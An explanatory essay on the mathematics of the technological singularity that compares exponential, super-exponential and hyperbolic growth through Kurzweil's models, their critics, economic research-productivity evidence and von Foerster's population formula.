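# Exponential or super-exponential: what kind of growth the technological singularity would be

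## What do "wall", "exponential" and "super-exponential" mean here?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change faster than people can follow or control. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. For a long time, mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it, but the heads of large AI companies now do too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was in the singularity, but he described the change as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

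Other writers would find that description contradictory, because they think of the Singularity as a wall, and an exponential curve has no wall. The disagreement is partly about facts about technology, but much of it is about words. "Wall" has at least three meanings in the debate, "singularity" has at least nine, and many people call any fast growth "exponential".

### Horizon, asymptote, halt

The best-known image of the wall comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He used the image to describe writers of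 "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. These writers could once set their boldest inventions millions of years ahead, but he wrote that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future.

Vinge's wall is a *prediction horizon*, a point in time past which present knowledge gives no useful forecast. It is a limit on what forecasters can predict, and growth need not be unusual at that date.

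In some growth models, the "wall" is instead a vertical line on a graph, which the curve approaches ever more closely but never crosses as the quantity grows past every finite value. The line is called a *vertical asymptote*, and the date at which the quantity becomes infinite is called a *finite-time singularity*. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "singularity" only in this sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before that date.

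"Wall" can also mean a barrier to AI progress. Yoshua Bengio, a founding figure of modern AI, told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", as Landymore reported in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. He meant that some unforeseen difficulty could stall progress, and he called this the unlikely scenario. In November 2026, the panel of AI100, a Stanford study that assesses the state of AI every five years, made a firmer claim. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel judged that scaling (building AI with ever more computing power and data) was running short of new high-quality data, and that computing for the most advanced models cost too much.

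But the panel also expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase of progress, so its claim is about the limits of one method and doesn't forecast an end to progress. Even that claim is open to dispute, since Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon.

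A halt in progress, which appears on a graph as a flattening curve, is the opposite of what Vinge meant by a wall. He did describe such a future, as the case in which the Singularity never happens. If nobody could automate the design work behind increasingly complex hardware, performance curves would level off, and people would live in what looked like a golden age and was also "an end of progress". Someone who expects AI to hit a wall therefore disagrees with someone who expects the Singularity to be a wall, even though they use the same word.

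### How one word came to have nine meanings

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence that gives no equation or date and doesn't mention thinking machines. It also doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the word.

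Both were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The function behaves more erratically there than it would near a vertical asymptote. We don't know whether either man meant the term so strictly.

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his university site, Vinge calls his January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In 1993 he quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge the essence was superhuman intelligence. Without it, in his view, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He credited the statistician I. J. Good with capturing the core of the process in 1965, when Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design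 better machines. He defended the word "singularity" as the name for "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

None of this commits Vinge to a growth law, and both sides of the argument about growth can quote the same page of his writing. He speaks of "an exponential runaway", but in the previous paragraph he expects each advance to produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". If every generation of machines brought the same percentage gain in less time than the last, growth would be faster than exponential, because the percentage gain per year would rise instead of staying constant.

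The confusion did not stay within one paper. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature:

- *Accelerating change*: exponential or super-exponential growth of technology, with economic growth and social change linked to it. Sandberg's main example is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.
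- *Self-improving technology*: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- *Intelligence explosion*: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as in Good's argument.
- *Emergence of superintelligence*: something smarter than people comes into existence, by whatever route.
- *Prediction horizon*: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Sandberg assigns this meaning to Vinge.
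- *Phase transition*: life or society shifts to a new form of organisation.
- *Complexity disaster*: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes, after which different dynamics must take over.
- *Inflexion point*: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration.
- *Infinite progress*: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time.

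Sandberg sorts ideas about the singularity into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Writers often combine them, but each can hold without the others. The balance of a savings account at fixed interest grows faster and faster, yet anyone can forecast it decades ahead. An AI system might redesign itself repeatedly but gain less each time, so its progress wouldn't accelerate. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems, and Ord deliberately includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

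Superintelligence does not require accelerating growth either. Sandberg sketches a model, based on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt. Because observers are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, they see almost nothing happening for a long time. Then the machines seem to leap through the narrow human range and beyond it, even though their intelligence has grown at the same rate throughout.

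Two entries on the list cause particular confusion in arguments. In the "inflexion point" meaning, the singularity is the moment when growth begins to slow, which is closer to the halt that AI sceptics predict than to anything in Vinge. "Infinite progress" is the only meaning that requires a vertical asymptote, and Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the word "singularity" has led readers to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. His complaint is fair, because arguing that nothing in a finite world becomes infinite doesn't rule out the other eight meanings.

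The list also puts exponential and super-exponential growth together in its first entry, even though the difference between them is the question here.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Let A be a quantity that grows with time t, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the output of an economy. Its speed of increase is dA/dt, the amount it gains per unit of time. Its *growth rate* is that speed divided by the quantity itself, (dA/dt)/A, which people usually quote as a percentage per year. The growth rate can fall while the speed stays constant or even rises. If A starts at 1 and gains 0.1 every year, its speed is constant, but its growth rate falls from 10% at the start to 5% after ten years, when A has reached 2.

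*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate. If the rate is k, then

A(t) = A₀ · exp(kt),

where A₀ is the starting value and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double, is 0.693/k (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by k). At 10% a year it is 6.9 years, and it stays at 6.9 years for as long as the growth remains exponential.

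An exponential has no special date, because any two stretches of the same length have the same shape once the vertical scale is adjusted. The "wall" that seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge of an ordinary chart is an effect of the axes. If the chart covers another twenty years and the vertical scale shrinks to fit, the old wall looks nearly flat and a new one appears at the new edge.

*Super-exponential growth* is growth whose percentage rate rises without limit, so its doubling time shrinks towards zero and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. If the rate climbs from 10% and levels off just under 30%, the growth looks super-exponential on a chart during the climb but doesn't meet the definition, because an exponential growing at 40% would eventually overtake it. Since every real record is finite, "super-exponential" applied to data can mean only that the growth rate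 rose over the period observed.

Everyday usage is looser. In Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" includes a "second level" at which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil classes this as exponential growth, but it is super-exponential under the definition above.

*Hyperbolic growth* is the best-known super-exponential kind. It has the form

A(t) = C/(T − t)^a,

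where C and a are positive constants and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T the denominator shrinks to nothing and A becomes infinite. The growth rate is a/(T − t), so it depends only on the time left: halve the distance to T and the percentage rate doubles. Here the calendar does contain a special date, and the chart has a vertical asymptote that no change of scale can remove.

### Three curves that start alike

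Growth can be super-exponential without heading for a vertical asymptote. In Ord's example, some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as exp(0.05t²), which has a finite value at every date. Readers of the recent economic models of AI might wrongly conclude that the growth must be hyperbolic.

The variant of this example below compares all three kinds of growth. Each quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year.

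| Year | Exponential: exp(0.1t) | Super-exponential, no asymptote: exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 5.75 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 141 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 362 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 399 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 403 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 3.6 billion | none |

The exponential always grows at 10% a year. The growth rate of exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) rises by ten percentage points every year. The hyperbola's growth rate is 1/(10 − t), which is only 20% at year 5 but reaches 100% at year 9. The two super-exponential curves are then growing at the same rate, but exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) is fourteen times as large as the hyperbola. The hyperbola becomes the larger of the two only about nine days before year 10, and it passes every finite number as year 10 approaches. After year 10 its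 formula gives negative values, which are meaningless for a quantity of this kind, while exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) reaches 3.6 billion at year 20 and stays finite in every later year.

Doubling times explain the difference. The hyperbola doubles for the first time after 5 years, again after another 2.5, then after 1.25, and so on. Each wait is half the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. For exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) the first three waits are about 2.9, 1.5 and 1.2 years. They go on shrinking towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, and infinitely many doublings would take for ever. (The general conditions for a vertical asymptote are stricter than a table of this kind can show.)

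These differences are not visible at the start. After one year, the largest and smallest of the three values differ by about 5%, which a modest measurement error would hide. After two years, exp(0.1t + 0.05t²) is clearly larger, but the exponential and the hyperbola are still only about 2% apart. An observer with two years of slightly noisy data could easily mistake the hyperbola, which becomes infinite in year 10, for the exponential, which will not have tripled by then.

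## What follows if understanding grows in proportion to what is already understood?

Since a short record cannot separate the three curves, anyone who expects one of them needs a reason from outside the chart. The usual reason is that knowledge builds on itself. Physicists learn faster with calculus than without it, and engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Suppose, then, that people add to their understanding at a speed proportional to how much they already understand. If A measures what they understand,

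dA/dt = kA,

where k is a constant. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate equals k however large A becomes, so A grows exponentially. The premise gives nothing faster.

If understanding grows in proportion to what is already understood, it grows exponentially. A civilisation that understands twice as much learns twice as fast, but it also has twice as much to learn before its understanding doubles again, so every doubling takes the same time. Without this feedback, people would learn at a constant speed and understanding would grow linearly. Many people expect growth to eventually outrun any fixed percentage because each discovery speeds up the next, but that effect is already what makes the growth exponential, and faster growth would require a further assumption.

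### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts with proportional growth before adding to it. He uses V for the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given price, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. He first assumes that V = c₁W, so engineers who know twice as much can build machines twice as powerful for the same price. He then assumes that dW/dt = c₂V, because engineers use computers as design tools and learn faster with better ones. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is the proportional premise with k = c₁c₂, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law", after Gordon Moore of Intel, who noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every two years.

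Kurzweil regards the first assumption as cautious, because separate inventions usually multiply one another's effects. The second is stronger than it looks, because it leaves out researchers and the possibility that the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

A regular Moore's Law did not fit his data. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where exponential growth is a straight line, and the points curved upward. Speed for the money had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001 it was doubling every year. To account for the bend he brought in a third quantity, N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that N grows exponentially too. Engineers now learn at a speed proportional to all the computing that the money buys, N times V. The growth rate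 of W becomes c₁c₂N, so it rises exponentially along with spending. The result is a *double exponential*:

W(t) = W₀ · exp[(g/n)(exp(nt) − 1)],

where g is the growth rate of knowledge at the start and n is the growth rate of spending. If knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year and spending grows at 5% a year, knowledge is growing at 27% a year after twenty years and at 74% after forty.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay has an algebra error here. Its last formula simplifies to exp(ct²), which is super-exponential but grows more slowly than a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the correct derivation. The correction doesn't affect whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date, since both formulas stay finite at every date.

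W grows faster than exponentially because spending on computing rises. Kurzweil describes a second feedback loop, in which more useful computers attract more investment, but in his equations spending rises on a fixed schedule. If spending levelled off, the growth rate of W would stop rising and W would go back to growing exponentially. Spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually take up the whole economy.

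Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began. Ordinary exponential growth is enough to produce this figure, without the second step. He says the rate doubles every decade, and if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, ten decades add up to 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

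### Where the year 2045 comes from

Because a double exponential has no vertical asymptote, Kurzweil cannot read the date of the Singularity off his curve, and he doesn't try to. The curve that he fitted to the machines of the twentieth century is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time on this curve falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. It is 8.4 months in 2044, 8.3 in 2045 and 8.2 in 2046, so nothing on the curve distinguishes 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity, from the years around it.

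Kurzweil gets his dates from levels of computing power. In his 2001 essay, he estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy as much computing as one brain around 2023 and as much as the whole human race around 2049. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) chose 2045 as the date because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

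AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from Kurzweil's book how he arrives at the figure of a billion. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will then roughly match the combined computing capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines will have a billion times that combined capacity. Kurzweil does not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough.

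AI Impacts, a project that examines forecasts about AI, could not see why the billionfold level should be decisive. It might serve as an upper limit by which something disruptive ought to have happened, but that does not explain why machines equal to all of humanity would not already be disruptive. If Kurzweil had chosen a million instead of a billion, his date would have been some years earlier, and the shape of the curve gives no reason to prefer either number. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, but expects brain research to provide the software in time.

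Other critics expected a more dramatic Singularity. *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a post to an internet mailing list, argues that Kurzweil's Singularity is just the ordinary progress of technology, because superhuman machines only keep progress on the curves he had already projected. This is a fair description of the equations, whose constants do not change when machines overtake people.

### "Always near"

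Kurzweil also describes the Singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", which is much harder to defend than his threshold. An exponential has no nearly vertical phase, because the point where the curve seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the axes.

Kevin Kelly bases an objection on this fact in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He imagines Benjamin Franklin charting progress up to his own day. Franklin, too, would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen. People could have drawn the same conclusion when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared, so the chart gives no evidence about any particular date.

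Kelly also criticized a chart on which Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology. It shows how long before the present each event happened and how much time passed until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall along a descending line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which implied that the singularity was happening now. But the gap between two past events can't be longer than the time from the first event to today, so the gaps on such a chart have to shrink towards zero as they approach the present, whatever year the chart is drawn.

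Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that exponential growth is common in nature and society and does not by itself make a quantity special. In a follow-up post, he pointed out that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, roughly a ten-billion-fold gain, without changing the nature of human existence.

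Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that it is invalid to extend a line on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic, but argued that the same curve can matter far more at one level than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later changed the world, although the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

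This is a good answer, since the world contains fixed quantities, such as the capacity of human brains, and a steadily rising line can cross one of them on a definite date even if the curve has no special points. Similarly, a pan of water that warms by the same amount every minute boils at a particular minute. But the growth law then no longer provides any evidence for a Singularity. The case for one depends entirely on the choice of threshold, which is the part of Kurzweil's argument that AI Impacts found arbitrary.

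Strictly, Kelly's objection applies only to a plain exponential, which looks the same from every point. On Kurzweil's double exponential, Franklin would have measured a much longer doubling time than anyone does today. The objection does not apply at all to a hyperbola, because its singularity has a fixed date.

Felten considered faster-than-exponential growth only briefly. He knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and thought that virtually nothing in the world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano disputed the second point in a comment under the post, citing the long history of population and output. In the follow-up post, Felten treats the possibility as ruled out. But he had not shown that there is no theoretical basis for it, and a small change to the equation at the start of this section supplies one.

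### Slightly more or less than proportional

Suppose that doubling A does not exactly double the speed of discovery. Economists usually allow for this by raising A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^p.

The power p is the *growth exponent*. The growth rate is now kA^(p−1), and each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate stays constant and the growth is exponential. As A increases, the growth rate falls if p is below 1 and rises without limit if p is above 1.

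With a starting value of 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at the date T = 1/((p − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. The curve 10/(10 − t) in the earlier table is the case p = 2 with k = 0.1.

In the next table every quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by 5% a year, so k is 0.05 throughout.

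| Growth exponent p | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 400 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 121 | never |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 83 million | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 485 million | never |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 4.9 billion | year 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite | none | year 40 |
| 2 | infinite | none | none | year 20 |

Doubling times show why even a p slightly above 1 produces an asymptote. For p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 40 years. For p = 1.01, the first doubling takes 13.8 years and each later one is only 0.7% shorter than the one before, but the series still adds up to a finite 2,000 years.

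In the table, an exponent of 0.99 gives growth that keeps slowing in percentage terms, 1 gives exponential growth, and 1.01 gives growth with an asymptote two thousand years away. After forty years, the three quantities differ by about 4%. The difference would hardly matter to people alive at the start, because the asymptote is too distant to affect their plans. A singularity within decades would require an exponent well above 1 or a high starting growth rate.

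Exact proportion is also a special case. Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution of this equation, because even a slight departure from p = 1 eventually leads to a different kind of growth. He adds that the name depends on assuming that the speed of discovery is a power of A, which is convenient but not necessary.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil shows that knowledge reaches a singularity if its growth rate is proportional to any power of existing knowledge above 1. He sets such laws aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the historical record.

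### What economists found when they tested the premise

Whether research really has an exponent of 1 is something that economists have tried to measure. Paul Romer's growth model of 1990, which many later models follow, assumes that it does. In the notation of Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and of the working paper that preceded it, Romer's assumption is

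(dA/dt)/A = αS,

where A is the productivity of the economy, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. If S stays fixed, this is the proportional premise with k = αS. A constant research staff keeps productivity growing exponentially for ever, and a government that permanently doubles the staff permanently doubles the growth rate.

In 1995 Charles Jones compared this assumption with American data. It implies that the growth rate should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. That number had multiplied, but growth in income per person had been roughly stable since 1870, and productivity growth had been stable or falling since the 1930s.

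Jones proposed a different equation, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here L is research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the output of ideas, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and represents the "fishing out" effect, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. With a fixed staff, the growth exponent is p = 1 − β, which is below 1, so knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially.

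Growth can still be exponential in Jones's model if the number of researchers, L, keeps growing. When L grows at n per cent a year, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, the only rate at which the additional researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. In this *semi-endogenous growth model*, new ideas come from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Jones traced that increase to a growing population, which technology had made possible.

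Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) then measured how fast ideas were getting harder to find. They treated growth as research productivity multiplied by the effective number of researchers, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. On Romer's assumption, research productivity should be constant. Because they could not simply count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

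Computer chips are the study's clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or grown steadily by about 35% a year. By the time of the study, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry had fallen by about 6.8% a year.

They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, by an average of about 10% a year, although they trust these figures less. For the whole United States economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, and slower growth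 accounts for less than a factor of 2. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Research productivity would have held steady across the economy if new fields had fully made up for exhausted ones, but it fell 41-fold. This counts against Kurzweil's argument, which a defender of proportional growth might use, that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and another takes over when it flattens out, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

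Other economists defended the premise the opposite way. As an economy grows, it adds products, and researchers spread out over more of them. The number of researchers per product and the growth each researcher achieves might then stay constant even as the national total of researchers rises sharply. Bloom and colleagues tested this idea by studying chips, seeds and diseases separately, and found falling research productivity in each. Neither defence accounts for both sets of results.

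The chip figures also give a rough estimate of the growth exponent, p. If doubling the staff doubles the output of ideas (λ = 1), research productivity falls β times as fast as chip density rises. Research productivity fell 6.8% a year while density rose 35%, so β is about 0.2 and p is about 0.8 for a fixed research staff. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, β is smaller and p is closer to 1. The same calculation for the whole economy gives a β well above 1 and a negative p, because research productivity fell 5% a year while the economy's productivity grew much more slowly than that. The exponent evidently depends heavily on what A measures.

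Kurzweil's second step combined a proportional law with exponentially growing resources and got a double exponential. If p is slightly below 1, the same resources produce only an ordinary exponential in the long run, with a growth rate of n/β. The chip industry fits this slower pattern, because an 18-fold increase in researchers produced steady growth without acceleration. Growth did speed up during the twentieth century in Kurzweil's series, which tracks calculations per second per $1,000, so the answer depends partly on which property of computers is measured. But exponential growth alone doesn't confirm that knowledge grows in proportion to existing knowledge, because a law with a lower exponent can produce it equally well if the research staff keeps growing exponentially.

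### Exponential effort and straight-line progress

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argues that science progresses roughly linearly rather than exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and grew about tenfold per 50 years in the twentieth century. Computing power also grew exponentially, and each discovery gave later researchers better tools. Yet he writes that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that the advance over those years may have been smaller than in the 50 years before.

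To explain the gap, Chollet built a toy model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each makes the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for those points. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He concludes that impact falls exponentially, so effort must grow exponentially just to keep progress steady.

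He then applies the idea to an AI system that rewrites its own code. Its discoveries make it faster, but each new one is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so its rate of progress falls towards zero. If people gave it exponentially growing computing power, it could progress linearly.

The model is weaker than the observation behind it. Chollet says he chose random numbers because he had no data. In an exponential decline, his three published averages would fall by a constant factor, but the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. He also assumes that the pool of discoveries is finite. With an unlimited pool, he concedes, progress would be proportional to effort, and even a finite pool could allow exponential progress at first if it held enough big discoveries. He models breakthroughs that open up new fields in the same way, as a finite pool that gets harder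 to draw on.

Felten used chess programs as an example in his second Princeton CITP post. Their skill, measured in the Elo ratings that players use, rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might be like chess. If a machine's speed of self-improvement grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow like t · log t, barely faster than a straight line. Felten does not claim to know that this is so, but he puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad takes a similar position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack adequate support.

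The case for linear progress is weakest in how it measures progress. Chollet reasonably rejects counts of papers and patents because they track how many people work in a field. He relies instead on a general impression of how much scientists understand, which no one has a unit for. Someone who counted what people can do with physics, instead of its fundamental laws, might not find linear progress. Chollet later added a note to the page that cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as the data he had lacked.

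Chess ratings have a unit, but whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on how that unit is defined. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, wherever the two stand on the scale. Each extra 100 points therefore multiplies the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength by about 1.8, so those odds grow exponentially when a player's rating rises linearly.

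Bloom and colleagues face the same difficulty because they define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, so chip density that grows by 35% every year counts as a constant flow of ideas. They call this definition a convenience and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. A comment on the paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. Chollet's straight line and the economists' exponential may therefore describe much the same history. On either scale, the number of researchers had to grow to keep progress steady, and in neither record did a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth.

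## Was growth ever faster than exponential before AI?

For most of history, additional researchers came from a growing population, which could grow only as fast as people learned to feed it. If knowledge lets the population grow and a larger population finds more knowledge, both might grow faster than exponentially, even though progress would slow with a fixed number of researchers. Economists and engineers have looked for this effect in estimates of world population and output going back thousands of years.

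### Infinite on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a doubt about the biology of populations. In a milk bottle full of fruit flies, crowding slows growth. The three, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, suspected that people differ from flies because people communicate. A population that can form coalitions faces nature almost as a single player, and a larger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

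N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of 2.01, so each doubling of the population also doubled its growth rate. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The formula becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of von Foerster's laboratory, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and notes that 13 November was his birthday. The fit was serious, though, and the engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have estimated the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

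*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted in October 2026, a month before the formula's date for infinite population, that world population was still finite. It was a little over 8 billion, whereas the formula gives about 2 trillion for that point.

The formula stopped fitting the data long before that. The next table compares it with the population figures for the second half of the century compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993).

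| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula: yearly growth over the next decade | Actual: yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

For the first decade after publication, world population ran ahead of the formula's prediction. Then growth stopped accelerating, and by the 1980s it was clearly slower than the formula required. The shortfall appeared in the population total some twenty years later than in the growth rate. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind soon afterwards. DeLong (1998) put it at 6 billion, when the formula gave 6.4 billion.

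### People, ideas and food

The engineers had a curve but no economic explanation for it. Kremer, an economist, built one from two old ideas.

One is that a larger population contains more inventors. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Once an invention exists, everyone can use it without using it up. If A is the level of technology and N the number of people, then

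(dA/dt)/A = gN,

where g is the research productivity of one person. This is Romer's equation with the whole population as the research staff.

The other idea is Thomas Malthus's, that technology limits how many people the land can support. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less food than the last, and income per person falls as the population grows. Kremer writes income per person as A/N^s, where s is the share of output that goes to landowners, perhaps a third at most. When income is above a certain level y, people have more surviving children and the population grows. When it is below y, the population shrinks. The population therefore keeps returning to the size at which income equals y:

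N = (A/y)^(1/s).

If s is one third, a doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people, at the same standard of living as before. The growth rate of population is 1/s times that of technology, so

(dN/dt)/N = (g/s)N.

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the growth exponent is 2, almost exactly the value that von Foerster and colleagues fitted.

This seems to clash with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. It doesn't, because that evidence concerns how much a given number of researchers can achieve, and here their number rises with every advance. Kremer also worked through his model with Jones's more general research equation. In terms of Jones's λ and β, the growth exponent for population becomes

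p = 1 + λ − βs.

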